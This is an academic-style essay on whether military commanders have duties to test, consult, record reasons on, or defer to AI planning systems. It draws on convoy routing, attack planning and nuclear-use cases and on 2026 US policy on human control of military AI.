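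Huemer's objection to thresholds is that two permissible actions can add up to a forbidden one. Suppose two operations would each save 400 soldiers but carry a 0.9 in a million chance of killing 100 million people. Each saves more lives than the 90 it is expected to take, so a leader may order either one, whether or not she orders the other. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8 in a million, which is over the threshold, so she may not order both, although they would save 800 soldiers with 180 expected deaths. If a government instead set one limit for all its operations in a year, whether an order was permissible would depend on what every other commander had ordered, and a life-saving operation in December could be forbidden because of one in March.

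It is better to count the risk of catastrophe alongside the other risks, in proportion to its probability. A government may think that the destruction of a society is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it also destroys institutions and what later generations would have inherited. If the government gives those deaths ten times the usual weight, the chance of catastrophe that offsets the lives of the 400 soldiers falls from 4 in a million to 4 in ten million. The 400 lives still count, and the extra weight favors a plan that lowers the chance of catastrophe as much as it counts against a plan that raises it by the same amount.

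Strawser's principle still holds in this case. It forbids a commander to protect soldiers by means that make the world worse, and a plan that adds more than 4 in a million to the chance of nuclear war makes the world worse on the evidence available when she chooses. If she rejects the satellite attack for that reason, the 400 soldiers face more danger than they would have under the AI's plan, but she has not exposed them to it needlessly. Premise 3 does need to change, however. It required the AI's plan to achieve the same goal with less lethal risk to the people under orders. It must also require that the plan not increase the chance of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the lives it saves.

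Premise 4 then requires evidence of this too, and no record could be long enough to provide it, so it has to come mainly from the plan itself. The leader needs to know what the plan would attack, how the enemy might interpret the attack and whether either side could stop afterwards. She can't examine any of this if the system gives her only a recommendation. Simpson counted the ability to explain a decision among the softer values that a commander may not put ahead of her soldiers' safety. But when a plan could provoke a nuclear-armed enemy, an explanation may be the only good evidence she can get that the plan is safe for her soldiers and everyone else.

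## Duties weaker than deference

A leader who cannot tell whether an AI's plan might provoke a nuclear war has no duty to follow it. But she may still wrong her soldiers if she never looks at its plans. If asking the system takes ten minutes and its advice sometimes saves lives, a leader who refuses to ask exposes her soldiers to a danger she could easily have reduced. The principle of unnecessary risk can therefore support duties that demand less than deference and require less evidence to justify.

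### Five duties

| Duty | What the principle has to establish | What the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and test AI strategists | Such a system has a realistic chance of saving soldiers, and testing it costs little by comparison | Money and staff time |
| Consult one before deciding | Its advice improves decisions on average, even after allowing for the delay | Time, and the chance to judge without its influence |
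| Give and record reasons for an override | Leaders make some bad overrides, and having to explain them would prevent enough of these to be worth the effort | The freedom to reject advice silently |
| Defer on a bounded class of decisions | Across that class, following the AI is safer than letting the leader choose case by case, and no stronger reason counts against it | Her own judgment in each case, but not control of the goal or the limits |
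| Defer on every decision | The same holds for all decisions, including whether to fight and for what | Final authority over the war |

Strictly, Strawser's principle covers a commander choosing among the means she already has. It needs a small extension to give ministries a duty to develop new ones, because a state that decides what its commanders will have also helps decide how much danger their soldiers face. Weak evidence that a system works can be enough to justify testing it, since a ministry can run the system alongside its staff without ordering anyone to follow it. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10 chance of working, and a working one would save 200 soldiers over a long war. If a test would reveal whether it works, testing saves 20 lives in expectation. Ministries don't have a duty to test everything, though, because the same money might save more lives if spent on armour.

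Consulting the AI may make it harder for a commander to think of a plan other than the one it recommends. She can limit this effect by writing down her own first choice before she reads the recommendation.

Under a duty to record reasons, the commander still makes the final decision. The main justification for this duty is that soldiers cannot question an override when it happens, but they or their families can examine a written reason later. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires a particular person to answer for it. A record provides only traceability, but an inquiry can hardly establish accountability without it.

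Deferring on a bounded class of decisions may be compatible with Filler's view that no commander should treat an AI's output as binding. He accepts that a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon to attack specified targets within set limits has delegated the execution and kept the responsibility. On his account, she exercises her judgment earlier, when she sets the limits. A commander who adopts a standing rule for supply routes could argue that she does the same when she adopts the rule.

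A duty to defer to an AI system on every decision would cover even the decision whether to keep deferring, so a leader could not withdraw a failing system unless the system recommended it.

### Three questions

Lin proposes that a use of AI in the nuclear field is less risky if the stakes are low, if companies already do something similar, and if people have time to review the output, can check it against known facts, can carry on if the AI fails, and have an independent way to limit the worst damage. Lin thinks nobody can put these six conditions on a single scale, but that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets.

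Deference needs a stricter test, in which a good answer on one point does not make up for a bad answer on another:

- Has someone with the authority to do so already fixed the goal?
- Does the system have a record in relevantly similar cases?
- Is the possible loss limited, and could the leader reverse the decision?

An AI system that had won a thousand simulated battles for a province would still have no special claim to decide whether the province was worth a war.

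The weaker duties can still apply when the answer to any of these questions is no. A leader who has not settled her goal can still ask for forecasts, and the lack of a track record is a reason to start testing the AI.

### Supply convoys, a plan of attack and nuclear use

| | Routing supply convoys | Choosing a plan of attack | Deciding on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal fixed? | Yes | Partly | No |
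| Relevant record? | Yes, after several hundred runs | Thin | None |
| Loss limited and reversible? | Mostly | Only in part | No |
| Strongest duty | Defer within limits | Consult, and explain overrides | Test, and consult on factual questions |

A headquarters that sends trucks to the front every day usually has a fixed goal, such as delivering 400 tonnes by Thursday. A randomised trial could show whether it loses fewer drivers on the staff's routes or the AI's. A dozen people might die on a bad route, but the headquarters could return to its old method the next morning. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example of such software, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s to optimise the transport of people and supplies. Lin also considers AI better suited to optimisation, where people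 can measure the results objectively, than to recommending courses of action.

If the AI does better in the trial, the commander should follow its routes even when another route looks better to her. She may make exceptions for facts the system lacks, such as a bridge that collapsed an hour ago, and her headquarters can list the kinds of exception in advance.

The headquarters should also decide in advance when to suspend the rule, because an enemy who learns which roads the system prefers could ambush several convoys at once. If the enemy normally attacks one run in 50, three or more attacks in a given set of 20 runs would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Going back to the staff's routes whenever that happens would limit the losses from a flaw nobody has found yet.

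A plan of attack is a harder case. The government may have ordered the army to take a river crossing before winter, but two plans that achieve this can leave the army in very different positions afterwards. The system's record will include few similar offensives. Even if a commander halts the offensive, she cannot bring back the soldiers who have died in it, and the enemy may already have responded by widening the war.

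She should therefore consult the system and explain any override. Suppose it recommends crossing in the north, with 60 fewer expected deaths than her plan to cross in the south. If she writes that the northern bridges can't carry tanks, according to this morning's engineering report, her staff can enter the report and run the system again. If it still recommends the north, perhaps because the new plan uses ferries, her stated reason no longer supports the southern crossing, and she has to give a better reason or change her mind. If she had written only that the northern plan felt wrong, nobody could have checked it. Parts of the attack, such as fuel deliveries, may still qualify for deference even if the whole plan does not.

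Nuclear use fails on all three questions. The decision depends on what a society is willing to risk and whom it is willing to kill, and good planning cannot settle that. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, in 1945, when no other state had them. In *Integrators at war*, Müller (not the Müller who wrote with Simpson), Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) find a similar shortage of evidence for advice on whether to go to war at all. They contrast such advice with a broken code, where the failure becomes evident once the enemy acts on the messages.

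A leader could still have a duty to consult AI on a narrow factual question, such as whether radar and satellite data conflict. Lin thinks AI might help people resolve conflicting signals faster, though it could also make false indications of an attack more likely. The leader would need to test the AI on such questions long before a crisis and keep a way of checking its answers without it.

Since a launch is irreversible, the duty to explain should also be stricter for an override that launches than for one that waits.

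### When approval becomes automatic

Critics can object that a duty to consult the AI will soon become deference in practice. A busy headquarters may begin by weighing the AI's advice and end by approving all of it. The commander would keep her formal right to refuse, but her soldiers would face the risks of deference without the limits that a deliberate rule of deference would have set.

Lin describes how this could happen to a national leader. A fully automated system gathers and assesses the satellite and radar data, then sends her a confident recommendation. She still makes the decision, but all her information comes from the system. Lin adds that people often defer too readily to computers, a tendency known as automation bias, though he offers no measurements of it among national leaders. Filler fears that commanders will become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", who answer for decisions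 they had no practical chance to change.

In studies of how judges and other civilians oversee algorithms, some people accepted poor recommendations and others rejected good ones. These studies give only a rough idea of what officers would do in a war.

Time pressure makes the objection stronger. If a system produces a plan every minute and a proper check takes ten, one officer can check only a tenth of the plans. She has to discard the rest or approve them unread, and an army that bought the system for its speed will not want to discard them. *Integrators at war* also recounts an evaluation of American planning software from 2003, in which users kept looking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the tool's more flexible but complex options. Displaying a system's reasoning may therefore not help much if nobody reads it.

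Requiring leaders to record their reasons can slow the slide into deference to AI, but only if the rule covers approvals of its advice as well as overrides. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that a Pentagon memo requires officials who deny a request to use defences against drones to document their rationale and send it to a joint task force. This makes refusing more work than approving, which is sensible because the memo is meant to remove delays. But if an army required reasons only for overriding AI advice, a tired commander could avoid the paperwork by accepting it.

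It would be better to have the commander write a sentence explaining her decision whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation, or to compare the choice she made before seeing it with her final one. An army could also mix plans with known faults into the real ones and withdraw the faulty plans before anyone carried them out. If a commander approved 15 out of 20 faulty plans, her approval would have become largely automatic, however good her written reasons looked.

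These weaker duties don't work when a commander has only 30 seconds to decide. For decisions that fast, the army has to choose beforehand between letting the system act within tested limits and not relying on it. If a commander had to approve each recommendation, she would be approving decisions she had no time to assess.

### What states now accept

The United States encourages its armed forces to adopt AI but also promises that people will remain in charge. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main text on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase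 has lacked a clear definition. Because the directive concerns weapons, it mostly does not cover software that only recommends plans.

The directive's wording may have changed, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, or until 3 September, to update it. The White House wanted the update to ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". Work on autonomous weapons has continued, and in December Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on plans for a dedicated command.

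Another document suggests that the Pentagon expects people to do less. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 but did not publish. In it, the military anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and expects AI to speed up operations. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine and the response can both be true for now, since the doctrine describes the future and the Pentagon was describing its present practice.

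In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that comes closer to the weaker duties. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, a way for people to intervene, and a central collection of data on failures and near misses. It would assign the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds. The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind a system's choice of targets. Those records cover the system's reasons, but a commander could still approve or override a choice without recording her own. The bill is not yet law. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed it among the measures that Congress had to negotiate and pass.

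On nuclear weapons, several states have promised human control. Lin collects the main statements:

- The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.
- Britain said in the same year that it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.
- France joined the United States and Britain in a similar statement, also in 2022.
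- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These promises rule out a duty to defer to AI on nuclear use, but they allow a leader to consult it. They may also allow automatic approval, because a president who signs whatever the system recommends is still formally in the loop. The word "informing" in the American promise seems to cover the assessment of warnings as well as the final order, but Lin finds it unclear how far "the loop" extends. He also thinks no state could verify another's compliance, since an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs.

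The American promise is a statement of policy, which a later administration can change. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that NSPM-11 replaced an earlier national security memorandum on AI and its guidance. The 2022 promise appeared in a separate document, the Nuclear Posture Review, and it is unclear whether the present administration has reaffirmed it. The Senate draft would put part of the promise into law by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

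Official rules give less guidance on the decision to go to war. Müller and colleagues note that two international frameworks, the American-led Political Declaration on military AI and the 2024 Blueprint for Action, do not distinguish between AI that helps fight a war and AI that helps decide whether to start one. Müller and colleagues suggest that Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, arguably covers both. That would support a duty to examine such systems before using them, although the review would be difficult because nobody can fully predict what the systems will recommend.

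The law of armed conflict also imposes a duty that could require commanders to use better decision aids, though it protects civilians rather than soldiers. Article 57 of the same protocol obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Gross argues that this duty can require the use of drones, and the same reasoning could extend to software. If a reliable system in the headquarters would show that a supposed barracks is a school, an officer who doesn't consult it has arguably failed to take a feasible precaution. But no settled reading of the article requires this, and legal scholars have written much more about the dangers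 of these systems than about a duty to use them. Even the broader reading would support consulting the system rather than deferring to it, because an officer can check a target with it and still make the decision herself.
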